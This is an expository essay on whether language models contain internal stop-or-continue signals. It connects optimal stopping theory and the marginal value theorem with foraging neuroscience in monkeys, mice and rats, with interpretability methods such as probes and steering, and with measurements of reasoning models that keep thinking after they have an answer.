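# Stop-or-continue signals inside language models

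## Stopping decisions and the tools for finding them in a model

A stopping decision is a choice between ending an activity now and spending more time or effort on it. Animals make such decisions when they feed. A bird on a berry bush finds fewer berries each minute, until it would do better to fly to the next bush. Biologists have described mathematically when it should leave, and neuroscientists have recorded brain activity that builds up before animals do so. A language model, which is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, faces similar choices. It can answer now or reason for longer, and it can keep trying an approach or drop it.

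It is an open question whether anything inside a language model resembles the animals' build-up. To find out, one would look for a stop signal, an internal quantity that tracks whether continuing is worth more than stopping and helps cause the decision to stop.

The question matters in practice because people now run language models as agents. An agent uses tools to run commands, edit files and search the web, then reads the results and acts again. It can stop too early and leave the job half done, or stop too late, running up a bill and perhaps changing things that were already fine. A runaway agent is one that continues when its operator would want it to stop. If agents do carry a stop signal, an operator might monitor it for warning of a runaway, or alter it to make the agent stop. Using the signal to stop an agent requires much stronger evidence than using it as a warning, because many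 things inside a network correlate with stopping without causing it.

### When stopping pays

Write s for the present situation, S(s) for the payoff of stopping in it, c for the cost of one more step, and s′ for the situation after that step. The optimal stopping rule is then

V(s) = max{ S(s), E[V(s′)] − c }

where E stands for the average over the ways in which the step might turn out. V(s) is the state value: how well the task should turn out from the present point, given good choices from here on. V appears on both sides, so one solves the equation backwards, starting at the last step the budget allows, where stopping is the only option left. The difference between the two terms in the braces,

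E[V(s′)] − c − S(s),

is the net value of continuing. When it is zero or below, stop. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning*, use the same quantity for language models under the name "continuation advantage".

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, applied the rule to models that write a program, receive its score on a set of tests and rewrite it. Three commercial models revised their programs ten times on each of 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while each round cost a steady quarter of a cent to one cent, depending on the model. Because the gains shrink and the cost per round stays constant, another revision eventually costs more than it is worth. When this happens depends on how good the program already is and how much the user cares about quality.

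Three invented states illustrate a less obvious feature of the rule. Success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and each step subtracts 0.05. In state A, the model has an answer that is 90% likely to be right, and one more step of checking would raise that to 91%. In state B, it has only a guess that is 10% likely to be right, but four more steps would raise that to 80%. In state C, the guess is also 10% likely to be right, and four more steps would raise that to 12%.

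| State | Chance of being right now | Chance after more work | Cost of that work | State value | Net value of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.04 | stop |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.50 | continue |
| C | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.18 | stop |

The model should stop in A, where the work is practically done, and in C, where it is hopeless. It should continue in B, whose state value lies between theirs. No single cut-off on state value separates A and C from B, so state value alone cannot be a stop signal. Two related measures also fail. The chance of eventual success with more work, ignoring costs, is 0.91 in A, 0.80 in B, and 0.12 in C, which is the same order as state value. The chance that the current answer is right does not distinguish B from C.

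The −0.18 for state C assumes that the model commits to all four steps at once. If it can stop after any step, and the small gain comes only with the fourth, the rule gives −0.05, because the model would take one step and then stop with the same poor guess, since the other three would still not be worth taking. The decision depends only on the sign, so it is the same in both cases.

Taking the steps one at a time also shows where the value in state B comes from. Suppose that there, too, the gain arrives only with the fourth step. The first step then costs 0.05 and improves nothing, but it is worth taking because it leads to the later gain. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a study of tuning procedures that can pause and resume training runs, splits the net value of continuing into two parts: the gain from the next step minus its cost, and an option value,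 which is the worth of the choices that the step opens up later. These parts are −0.05 and +0.55 in B, and −0.05 and zero in C. A quantity that tracked only the next step's payoff would therefore be the same in both states.

Looking one step ahead is sometimes enough to decide whether to stop. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, show that this holds when gains never grow from one step to the next. The code revisions that Hammar and colleagues measured nearly meet this condition. Searching for a bug may not, since nine steps can fail before one finds it.

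*OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) proved that the loss from tracking only whether the current answer is right has no upper limit. The proof uses two equally common states. In an example withiillustrative numbers, the current answer is 1% likely to be right in both states, a correct answer scores 1, and each token of further reasoning subtracts 0.05 from the score. In the good state, one more token makes the answer certainly right, while in the bad state, further reasoning uses 19 tokens and ends in a wrong answer. A policy that can distinguish the states averages 0.48. A cut-off based on correctness must treat them alike, so its best option is to stop in both, which scores 0.01. The ratio between these scores can be made as large as one likes by lowering the initial chance of being right and lengthening the useless reasoning to match.

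That example is deliberately extreme, and the difference in practice is smaller and less consistent. Ehab and colleagues trained a small add-on, called a stopping head, to maximise accuracy minus a penalty for length. They compared it with a head of the same design that predicts correctness and stops the model when the prediction exceeds a cut-off. They tested both on a set of competition mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an openly available reasoning model. Without either head, the model used 3,377 tokens of reasoning on average and got 77.4% of the problems right. It used 2,247 tokens and got 76.9% right with the correctness head, and used 1,325 tokens and got 78.1% right with the stopping head. On the same problems with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the stopping head again saved more tokens, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.4%, compared with 92.0% for the correctness head.

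The stopping head works from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Its success is evidence that the activations contain information relevant to stopping, but not that the model uses this information when it stops without the head. The head also had its own retrained copies of the model's last two layers, which helped it.

The three-state example leads to the same decisions if each step is penalized by a discount, here γ = 0.95, instead of a subtraction. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies how long an agent should reason before each action, multiplies the payoff by γ for every checkpoint that passes. It scores an early stop by whether it yields the same action as the full reasoning would. With the discount, waiting is worthwhile if the logarithm of the success chance rises by at least −log γ per checkpoint,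 which is about 0.051 for γ = 0.95. The gain per step is 0.011 in state A, 0.52 in B and 0.046 in C, so the decisions are again stop, continue, stop.

A fixed limit on the number of steps is useful as a backstop, but it cannot distinguish an agent in state B from one in state C. Salla and Stepputtis work out what such a limit gives up. Suppose that three quarters of cases need one step and the rest need eight. A policy that can tell the cases apart gives each one the steps it needs and uses 2.75 steps on average. Any schedule that uses the same average without distinguishing between cases must stop some of the hard ones too early. Gong and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering the net value of continuing. If that value is positive in some of the states a run may reach and negative in others, a rule based on the step count alone will make the wrong decision in some of them.

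### Leaving a patch

Foraging theory deals with the decision to stop foraging in one place and move to another. A patch is a local source, such as a berry bush, whose yield falls as the forager uses it. The ecologist Eric Charnov published the central result, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. A forager that wants the highest long-run intake should leave its patch when its intake there drops to the "average capture rate for the habitat" (Charnov, quoted in Dunning, 1988, *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*). That average includes time spent travelling between patches.

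Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, write the theorem as an equation. Let F(t) be the total gain after t seconds in a patch, F′(t) the rate of gain at that moment, and T the travel time. If all patches are alike, the best leaving time t* satisfies

F′(t*) = F(t*) / (T + t*).

The left side is the rate at which the patch yields food now, and the right side is the average rate over a whole cycle of travelling and feeding. For example, a patch might hold 10 units of food and yield them ever more slowly, so that F(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/10)) and F′(t) = e^(−t/10). With a travel time of 10 seconds, the two sides are equal at about 11.5 seconds, when the forager has eaten 6.8 units and leaves nearly a third of the food behind. With a travel time of 30 seconds, it should stay for about 17.5 seconds and eat 8.3 units, because reaching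 the next patch takes longer.

Fourteen seconds after the forager arrives, the patch yields 0.25 units a second in either habitat. Where patches are 10 seconds apart, the average rate is 0.32 and the forager should already have left, but where they are 30 seconds apart, the average is 0.17 and it should stay. The right decision therefore depends on the habitat as well as the patch. In *MVT Explorer*, an interactive demonstration of the theorem, Pavlic (2026) describes the average rate as an opportunity cost of time. This connects the average rate to the stopping rule, because the forager gives up whatever it would gain elsewhere during each second it stays in the patch.

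Counterintuitively, doubling the food in every patch does not change the leaving times, which stay at 11.5 and 17.5 seconds because both sides of the equation double. Calcagno and colleagues proved that this holds for any gain curve as long as all patches are alike. If only the other patches improve, the forager should leave its present one sooner, even though that patch has not changed.

Animals roughly follow the marginal value theorem. In *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem*, Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2024) had eight mice run back and forth along a track between two spouts that gave sugar water at a falling rate. The mice stayed longer at a spout when the rate fell slowly and when the track was four metres long instead of one, as the theorem predicts, though the effect of track length was fairly weak. They also stayed longer than was optimal, especially when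 the rate fell quickly.

An animal that overstays in this way may still have a good stopping mechanism. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020) point out in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* that the theorem assumes a forager already knows the average rate of its habitat. The theorem also doesn't explain how an animal might compute the comparison. They modelled an ideal forager that has to infer how rich its patch is from the timing of what it finds. Under heavy uncertainty, even this forager tends to stay too long in poor patches and leave rich ones too early. Similarly, a language model that persists with a hopeless task may weigh effort against its chance of success sensibly but overestimate that chance.

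### Switching and halting

A forager that leaves a patch keeps foraging. Dunning notes that it may visit many patches in a single bout, and that some models of patch choice depend on this. Leaving a patch is therefore a form of switching, which means leaving one line of work for another. Halting means ending the run altogether. The marginal value theorem covers switching but has no term for halting.

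The distinction between leaving a patch and halting also applies to models, because foraging includes more than the search for food. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, count searching for information and searching one's own memory as foraging problems. A model leaves a patch when it abandons one way of proving a theorem and tries another, and it halts when it gives its answer.

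Confusing the two can reverse the meaning of a result. In state C, four more steps on the current approach would raise the chance of success only from 0.10 to 0.12. If a new approach would take six steps and raise the chance to 0.70, its net value is 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.30, so the model should switch to it and keep working. A signal for "this approach is failing" would be strong at that point, and amplifying it would make the run longer. One candidate for such a signal is the value axis, a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that tracks whether the model expects its current approach to succeed.

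The formula in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* separates the two decisions. At each point it compares the value of stopping with that of the best way to continue, including lines of work set aside earlier, and its option value includes the chance to switch later. Stopping is right only when no way of continuing has a positive net value. This condition is hard to meet for an agent with a shell and a web browser, which nearly always has something else to try.

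### How a language model stops

At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks a token. The vocabulary includes an end-of-text token, which gets a probability in the same way as any other token. Generation ends when the software picks it.

Reasoning models have an additional stopping point, the end-of-thinking token, which separates their working from their answer. Reasoning can continue past this token. When Ehab and colleagues ended the working early and let the models answer freely, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a model derived from it and trained for brevity kept reasoning inside the answer, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only the answer. Showing that a model's thinking has been shortened therefore requires counting the tokens both before and after the end-of-thinking token.

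Agents stop in a third way, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for the company's coding agent, Codex. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user and no tool call, which returns control to the user. The message is often a report of finished work, but it may also be a question, so the end of a turn can be just a pause.

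Each pass through this cycle normally ends with its own end token, even when it contains a tool call. A model may therefore end its text two hundred times in a run but halt only once. A direction that makes the end-of-text token more likely might shorten every reply without changing the length of the run, or it might lengthen the run if the agent does less per step. The decision to halt lies in whatever makes the model write a closing message instead of another tool call.

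Some runs end for reasons external to the model, such as a step limit, a timeout, or a user closing the window. Researchers looking for a stop signal have to exclude these runs or treat their natural end as unknown, because the activations may contain no sign that the run was about to end.

### Reading and changing activations

Today's language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the vector, often several thousand numbers long, that the transformer carries from layer to layer for each token. Every layer reads it and adds to it. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones through the residual stream, so it is the natural place to look for a stop-or-continue signal.

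A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might record the residual stream at the end of each paragraph of reasoning, label each recording by whether the model would have answered correctly at that point, and fit a weighted sum of the activations to those labels. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, though later layers may not use it.

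A probe also learns only what its labels contain, and labels taken from finished runs can hide the value of continuing, which a stop signal should track. In a minimal example from Salla and Stepputtis, a network can act after one round of internal processing for a reward of 0, or after two rounds for a reward of 1, and it does each some of the time during training. Two predictors, one trained on the activations after each round, learn to forecast the reward the network received. Both predict the same average, because neither set of activations indicates when the network will act. The difference between their forecasts is therefore zero, although a second round raises the reward by 1. Measuring the value of continuing requires stopping some runs and continuing others from the same point, then comparing the rewards. Ehab and colleagues did part of this when they cut each reasoning trace after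 every step and asked for an answer. This measured the reward for stopping at each step, but they observed only one continuation from each step.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. It is the main way to test whether a direction causes a behaviour. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as the residual stream vector, and the researcher chooses how strongly to add it and at which layers. For example, steering with the halt vector, a direction in a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, changes how long the model thinks.

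The simplest way to get a direction is to take the average activation in one condition, such as just before the model stops, and subtract the average in another, such as at matching points where it continues. The result is called a difference-of-means direction. Researchers can use it as a probe, by measuring how far a new activation lies along it, or to steer the model. The direction includes everything that differs on average between the two conditions, including unwanted differences. For example, if the stopping examples sit later in the text on average, the direction will partly encode position.

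Features are found differently, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to split a model's activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is one of the directions it finds. The advantage is that researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. They label a feature afterward by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what it stands for, and they need to test that guess before they can rely on it.

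Most results on probes are reported as an AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a probe gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two moments at which the model stopped, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three at which it went on, it ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.83. Of the three states from earlier, A and C are moments to stop and B is a moment to continue. The net value of continuing separates them perfectly. State value gets one pair right and one wrong, whether high or low values are taken to mean stop, so it scores 0.5. In a set of tasks with many cases like C and few like A, the same state value would look like an excellent stop signal. An AUROC therefore means little without a description of the cases used to compute it.

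### Four tests for a stop signal

A candidate stop signal can meet some parts of the definition without meeting the others. Four tests cover the definition by checking whether the candidate predicts the decision to stop or continue, responds to costs and alternatives, controls the decision, and transfers to new tasks.

Prediction is the easiest to check. A stop signal should predict the stop at least before the model begins to write its closing words. Just before an end-of-text token, the last layers must already favour that token, so a probe at that point will score close to 1 without showing how the model decided to stop. The signal should also predict the stop better than the token count alone. Long runs tend to be nearer their end than short ones, so a probe may have learned little more than the number of tokens so far.

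State value could pass the first test on a suitable set of tasks, so the signal must also respond to costs and alternatives, not only to the chance of success. In state A, lowering the cost of a step from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the net value of continuing from −0.04 to +0.005, which makes the extra check worthwhile, but state value barely changes, from 0.90 to 0.905. An experimenter can run a similar test on a real model by keeping the problem fixed and changing the cost of further work, the reward for an early answer or the appeal of another approach, much as Webb and colleagues lengthened the track for their mice. Before looking for the signal, the experimenter has to check that these changes affect the model's behaviour. If a model ignores the cost of its steps, it doesn't need to track the net value of continuing, and a search for such a signal is unlikely to find one.

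The stopping head in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* receives the discount as an input, so it is designed to respond to the penalty for continuing. A language model has no such input and would have to get that penalty from its training or its instructions.

A signal controls stopping, rather than merely accompanying it, only if changing the signal changes stopping more than a matched random change does. A matched random change is a push of the same size, at the same layers, in an arbitrary direction. The comparison is essential because a hard enough push in almost any direction disturbs a model, which may then break off or ramble for reasons unrelated to value. Salla and Stepputtis built a network whose value predictions would fail this test. After each round of processing, one output predicts future reward and another decides whether to stop. Both outputs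 use the same internal vector, and neither uses the other. The value predictions can be informative, but Salla and Stepputtis prove that replacing them with arbitrary numbers in the trained network changes no stopping decisions. The predictions mattered only during training, when they helped shape the vector that both outputs share.

A candidate can also pass the control test but fail the sensitivity test. Adding a direction that only raises the probability of the end-of-text token makes a model stop sooner, far more reliably than adding a random one does. Such a direction may be useful for stopping a model, but it carries no information about whether the model should stop.

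The last requirement is that the signal works on tasks it was not fitted to. Ehab and colleagues trained and tested their stopping head only on mathematics and leave coding and science to future work. Gong and colleagues trained their controller on examples from seven datasets and ran it on sixteen, ranging from arithmetic to long documents. The controller has 582 trained parameters and reads four summary numbers from the model's internal state. It also chose which earlier reasoning steps the model could see, so its gains in accuracy can't be attributed to better stopping. Transfer is also the hardest requirement to test for runaway agents, because the runs that matter most are long, rare and unlike one another. A probe fitted to short problems with known answers has had no similar runs in its training data.

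## What recordings from foraging animals show

The best-known candidate for a stop signal in a brain comes from two macaque monkeys that foraged for juice on a screen. In *Neuronal basis of sequential foraging decisions in a patchy environment* (Hayden, Pearson and Platt, 2011), each monkey repeatedly chose between two rectangles. If it looked at the short blue one, it stayed in the patch and received juice after 0.4 seconds, starting at 306 microlitres and shrinking by about 19 microlitres each time. If it looked at the tall grey one, it left the patch and waited between 0.5 and 10.5 seconds, which stood for travel time, before the juice returned to its full amount. The height of the grey rectangle showed the length of the delay. The monkeys stayed in a patch longer when the delay was longer, and they earned over 95% of the juice that an ideal forager would have earned.

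Meanwhile, the researchers recorded single neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner face of the frontal lobe. These neurons fired at every decision to stay. Their response grew from one decision to the next, and the monkey left the patch when the response reached a certain level. Although the juice shrank at about the same rate on short and long visits, the review *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience* reports that the response climbed fastest on the shortest ones. The firing therefore carried information about the coming decision beyond the size of the reward.

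When the journey to the next patch was longer, the response grew less with each decision to stay and had to reach a higher level before the monkey left. In an invented example with a short journey, the response grows by 2 spikes a second per decision and the monkey leaves when the response reaches 10, after five decisions. With a long journey, the response grows by 1.5 per decision and the monkey leaves when it reaches 12, after eight decisions.

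Hayden and colleagues describe the signal as the relative value of leaving, which is the negative of the net value of continuing in the patch. But a signal that tracked this value exactly would be zero at every exit. These neurons had a different level at exit for each travel time, so part of the comparison seems to happen elsewhere. In the example, an animal with a response of 11 would leave where journeys are short but stay where they are long, so a cut-off fitted in one habitat would fail in the other.

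### Ramps, steps and resets

Recordings from mice show in more detail how such activity might build up. Bukwich, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive integration of time and reward explains value-sensitive foraging decisions*, had mice run on a treadmill through a virtual corridor. A mouse entered a patch by stopping at a cue and left by running on. In the patch, drops of water came at random, but less and less often. The nine kinds of patch combined three drop sizes (one, two or four microlitres) with three starting frequencies.

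The mice stayed longer in richer patches, but they did not follow the marginal value theorem closely. In every patch the chance of a drop fell exponentially, with a time constant of eight seconds. A forager that leaves when its intake falls to a fixed rate r should therefore leave at

t = 8 ln(mp / r),

where m is the size of a drop and p the starting chance of one per second. Doubling m adds 8 ln 2, or about 5.5 seconds, whether the drop grows from one microlitre to two or from two to four. In the mice, the second doubling added more time than the first. They also left rich patches too early and poor ones too late, much like the ideal forager that Kilpatrick and colleagues modelled under heavy uncertainty.

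A running total described the mice better. In it, time pushes the mouse towards leaving and rewards push it back:

x(t) = x₀ + a·t − R·n(t)

Here n(t) is the number of drops so far, R is the amount each drop subtracts, and a is how fast the total rises, which is slower when the drops are large. The higher x is, the more likely the mouse is to leave in the next second. In a 2023 preprint of the study, this model fitted behaviour better than both a model that ignored rewards and one that reset to x₀ after each drop. A comparison of two reward sequences also supports the model. On some visits, drops came at zero, one and two seconds, and on others only at zero and two. If each drop reset the total, it would be the same after the last drop in both cases, but nearly all the mice waited longer after three drops than after two.

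The model also needed a term for patience, because some mice waited far longer than others, and the same mouse waited longer on some days or in some parts of a session. Bukwich and colleagues estimated a mouse's patience at each patch from how long it stayed at neighbouring patches, and let that estimate change how fast the total rose. With this term, the model explained a median of 54% of the variance in the length of single visits. Because the estimate comes from the mouse's other stays, it describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it. It does show that a slowly changing background state can make an animal respond quite differently to identical rewards.

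The team recorded 6,090 units, each probably a single neuron, across the frontal cortex and the regions beneath it. About a quarter responded to the task. In the most prominent group, of 568 units, firing climbed while the mouse waited, dropped when water came, and reached a similar level before each exit, as the running total should. A linear model could decode this total from the neurons, but it could decode the rival totals about as well. In the preprint, the neurons accounted for 35% of the variance in the total that best fitted behaviour, 38% in the one that resets and 31% in the one that only counts time. These totals resemble one another because they all rise during a visit, so decoding cannot show which of them the brain uses, and probes on language models have the same problem.

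Sutlief and colleagues (2026), in *Accumulation of neural state transitions in dorsomedial striatum predicts patch foraging decisions*, found something closer to a reset. Their ten mice moved between two ports. One port, the patch, gave drops at random and at a falling rate. The other gave four drops over either five or ten seconds, depending on the part of the session. Mice left the patch sooner when the other port gave drops faster, as the marginal value theorem predicts. The best leaving time in this task depends only on the time since entry, because one drop gives no information about the next, but the mice relied mainly on the time since their last drop. They still collected drops at 88% of the best possible rate when the other port was fast and 93% when it was slow.

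The recordings came from the dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. About half of the 1,849 units there switched abruptly from one firing rate to another after each drop. Each unit had its own typical delay, so the number that had switched climbed steadily until the next drop set it back. In one session with 19 such units, the mouse tended to leave when about 15 had switched. The count climbed faster before earlier exits, and the time it crossed a threshold explained 39% of the variance in exit times.

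These steps may be compatible with the ramps in the frontal cortex. Bukwich and colleagues compared a gradual climb with a single jump, and the climb fitted better in all 16 sessions they tested. But they fitted both models to the summed firing of a group of neurons, which would also climb gradually if the neurons jumped one after another, as they seem to in the striatum.

Reviewers questioned what the striatal count measures. A mouse has to start moving to leave, and activity that prepares the movement would also peak at the exit. They also noted that the count can only rise during a wait. The chance of leaving rises too, so any growing quantity might predict exits about as well. One reviewer proposed pairing the neural record of each visit with the exit time of a different visit. If the count reflects the decision made on the visit when it was recorded, this mismatch should make the prediction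 much worse.

Sutlief and colleagues replied that they would look for the same build-up at the other port, but warned that finding it would not prove that the signal reflects movement, because mice also time their departure from that port. Both doubts apply to language models. Just before a model stops, its last layers favor the end-of-text token, which is the counterpart of preparing to move. Researchers could also swap stopping times between reasoning traces, as the reviewer suggested doing between visits.

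Even a perfect reading of value might predict exits only loosely. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed data from 68 people and eight rats. They used a rule in which the chance of leaving at each step is

1 / (1 + exp(c + B·r)),

where r is the current reward, B is the weight the forager gives it, and c is a constant bias. This random element was enough to explain how much leaving times varied. Under such a rule, the forager's valuation can follow the same course on two visits that end at different times. Language models usually choose tokens at random from a distribution, so some of the variation in when they stop may have the same source.

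A forager's estimates can also differ from the true values. In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, a compressed summary of prefrontal activity predicted the monkeys' next choices better than the true task variables did. A probe trained on whether a model's answer is correct may likewise miss the estimate the model acts on.

### Value or difficulty

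Activity that rises before an animal leaves might reflect how attractive leaving has become, or only how hard the choice is. The dispute over these two readings began with brain scans of people doing a task in which they saw a pair of options and either played for one of them or searched for a new pair. The review *Revisiting foraging approaches in neuroscience* recounts that Kolling and colleagues (2012) found that activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex rose with the value of searching, and interpreted it as a signal of that value.

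When Shenhav and colleagues (2014) used a wider range of search values, activity rose and then fell as searching became more attractive, but it rose steadily as the choice became harder. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, which simulates the task with a computational model, notes that activity increased in both experiments at low search values, where their ranges overlap.

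Let x be the value of leaving a patch minus the value of staying. *Rat Anterior Cingulate Cortex Continuously Signals Decision Variables* (Kane, James and colleagues, 2022) defines difficulty as −|x|, which is greatest when the two values are equal. When x is negative, −|x| equals x, so the value and difficulty accounts make identical predictions. They differ only when x is positive, where the relative value of leaving keeps growing but the choice gets easier. A forager that leaves as soon as x reaches zero never enters that range, so ordinary patch foraging can't distinguish value from difficulty.

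Defenders of the value account criticised the later experiment. *Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex* points out that the experiment's participants were reluctant to search. They searched barely 80% of the time even when searching was most clearly worthwhile, and their point of indifference was far from where the two values were equal. The paper recommends better training and an evenly sampled range of values for both options. *The effect of self-focus on personal and social foraging behaviour*, however, replicated the link between cingulate activity and difficulty in a further imaging study. This strengthens the case that difficulty matters but doesn't exclude a value signal in the same region.

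The confound is at least as serious in language models. A model halfway through a failing proof is probably both unlikely to succeed and unsure what to do next, so a probe for low value may detect uncertainty instead. In the invented states A, B and C, the net values of continuing are −0.04, +0.50 and −0.18, so the choice is hardest in A, next hardest in C and easiest in B. Difficulty therefore perfectly separates A and C, where stopping is right, from B, where continuing is right (an AUROC of 1), although it contains no information about which choice is right.

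If we add a finished task whose only remaining step has a cost of 0.90 and no gain, the AUROC of difficulty falls to 0.67, because stopping is obviously right and the choice is easier than in B. An experiment needs easy decisions to stop as well as hard ones, or a measure of hesitation can be mistaken for a stop signal.

### Silencing the signal

Kane and colleagues, including Shenhav, tested whether activity in the anterior cingulate cortex helps cause rats to leave a patch. The rats could press a lever for sugar water, receiving less with each press, or poke their noses into a hole and wait ten seconds for a fresh patch. In 11 rats, cingulate activity closely followed the quantities that the marginal value theorem compares. The rats also took longer to respond as a patch ran down, which could mean that the choice was getting harder or they were losing interest in the shrinking reward.

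In other rats, the team injected drugs that silence the region. These animals stayed longer in their patches and their response times changed, but they still followed the theorem's leaving rule. In a model fitted to their choices, the longer stays came from parts of the process other than the comparison between staying and leaving. The team concludes that the region encodes these variables "for reasons unrelated to patch-leaving decisions". It may do so to monitor performance or to regulate how vigorously the animal works.

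The rats still adjusted to value without cingulate activity, which is evidence that this activity is not the stop signal, even though it predicts when an animal will leave, changes with travel time, and affects how long the animal stays when removed. In steering experiments, if altering a direction in a language model makes its runs longer, researchers should therefore also check whether the altered model still responds to costs and alternatives. If it does, the comparison that governs stopping probably happens somewhere else.

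The result in rats may not hold for monkeys, and another region may have taken over when the drugs silenced the cingulate cortex. Damage to the cingulate cortex does impair foraging. *Abrupt changes in the patterns and complexity of anterior cingulate cortex activity* cites lesion studies in which rats collected less food, and others which found that the region is important for sustaining rewarded responses in monkeys. Lesions are too crude to show which of the region's signals mattered.

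Activity that encodes a behaviour without being necessary for it also occurs outside foraging. In *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions*, mice learned to avoid a threat at the same rate as control animals while researchers suppressed their medial prefrontal cortex with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off.

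Some interventions do change how long animals persist. *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions* reports that mice gave up waiting for a reward sooner when light inhibited their serotonin-releasing neurons. Serotonin might therefore contribute to something like patience, but the task had no depleting patch, and the result does not show that these neurons compare staying with leaving. Kingsbury, May and Uchida (2026) studied the decision more directly in *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations*. In foraging mice, dopamine signalled the difference between expected and actual reward, and the team used light to mimic these signals. They conclude that dopamine shapes foraging by teaching the animal what to expect, which is different from triggering its decision to leave.

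These experiments need good controls for the same reason that steering experiments need a matched random direction. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, a study of why mice repeat choices, placed light fibres on the brain's surface in six mice and a millimetre deeper in seven others. An effect found only in the first group could not come from light leaking into deeper tissue.

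The striatal count has so far led only to a prediction. Sutlief and colleagues expect that suppressing the striatum would make exits more variable and less sensitive to recent rewards and to the other port. They say their hypothesis would be wrong if exits stayed as predictable and as sensitive as before. None of these experiments raised or lowered a recorded ramp during a visit and showed that the time of exit shifted accordingly.

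### Agents trained to forage

Before anyone looked for foraging signals in language models, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues looked for them in much smaller networks in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022). They trained 12 agents with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agents moved around a simulated field with two patches. Each step inside a patch gave about 1% less reward than the one before, and entering one patch refilled the other. A patch's colour showed how much reward it currently gave, so the agents did not have to estimate this from memory.

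The agents learned to leave after about 122 steps on average, when a patch was yielding less than a third of its starting reward. They stayed about ten steps longer for each extra metre between patches. They left 15.8 steps later than the marginal value theorem prescribes, and many animals also overstay. But the training had discounted future rewards, which makes a distant fresh patch worth less and a longer stay correct. Once Wispinski and colleagues allowed for this, the average difference from the optimum was 0.9 steps, which is indistinguishable from zero. An agent that seems to stop too late can therefore be stopping at the right time for the objective it was trained on. The same caution applies to a language model that seems to reason for too long, since its training may have penalized extra tokens only slightly or not at all.

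*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that learn to predict their surroundings with agents that learn only which actions lead to reward. The predicting agents came closer to the theorem's leaving times. The algorithms differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate prediction as the cause.

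Wispinski and colleagues then examined one agent's LSTM, a layer of 256 units that carries memory from step to step. As in the monkeys' neurons, activity in some units rose during a visit, and it rose faster on visits that ended early. A pattern shared across units, which accounted for about 14% of the layer's variability, did the same.

The resemblance was weaker when the distance between patches changed. In the monkeys, a longer journey slowed the rise in activity and raised the level at which they left. In the agent, the speed of the rise did not change significantly, but the activity covered a greater range before the agent left. Similar behaviour can therefore come from different internal mechanisms, even when activity rises in both systems. Wispinski and colleagues caution that neither their agents nor animals necessarily decide by accumulating evidence to a threshold. They do not report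 changing the LSTM's activity to test whether the agent would leave at a different time, although this is far easier to do in an artificial network than in a brain.

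## How language models behave when they could stop

A search for a stop signal is most promising in a model whose stopping depends on what further work would bring. Reasoning models often continue long after they have an answer, which casts some doubt on whether their stopping depends on this. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) measured this extra thinking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics problems. The model's answer probability settled after a median of about 1,650 tokens, but its thinking ran to a median of about 3,700, or 2.24 times as long. These figures exclude the 13% of runs in which the probability did not settle within the 16,000-token limit.

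The extra thinking also seemed to lower accuracy. Compared with stopping at the best moment, continuing changed a right answer to a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong answer on only 5.1%. Stopping at that moment would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%.

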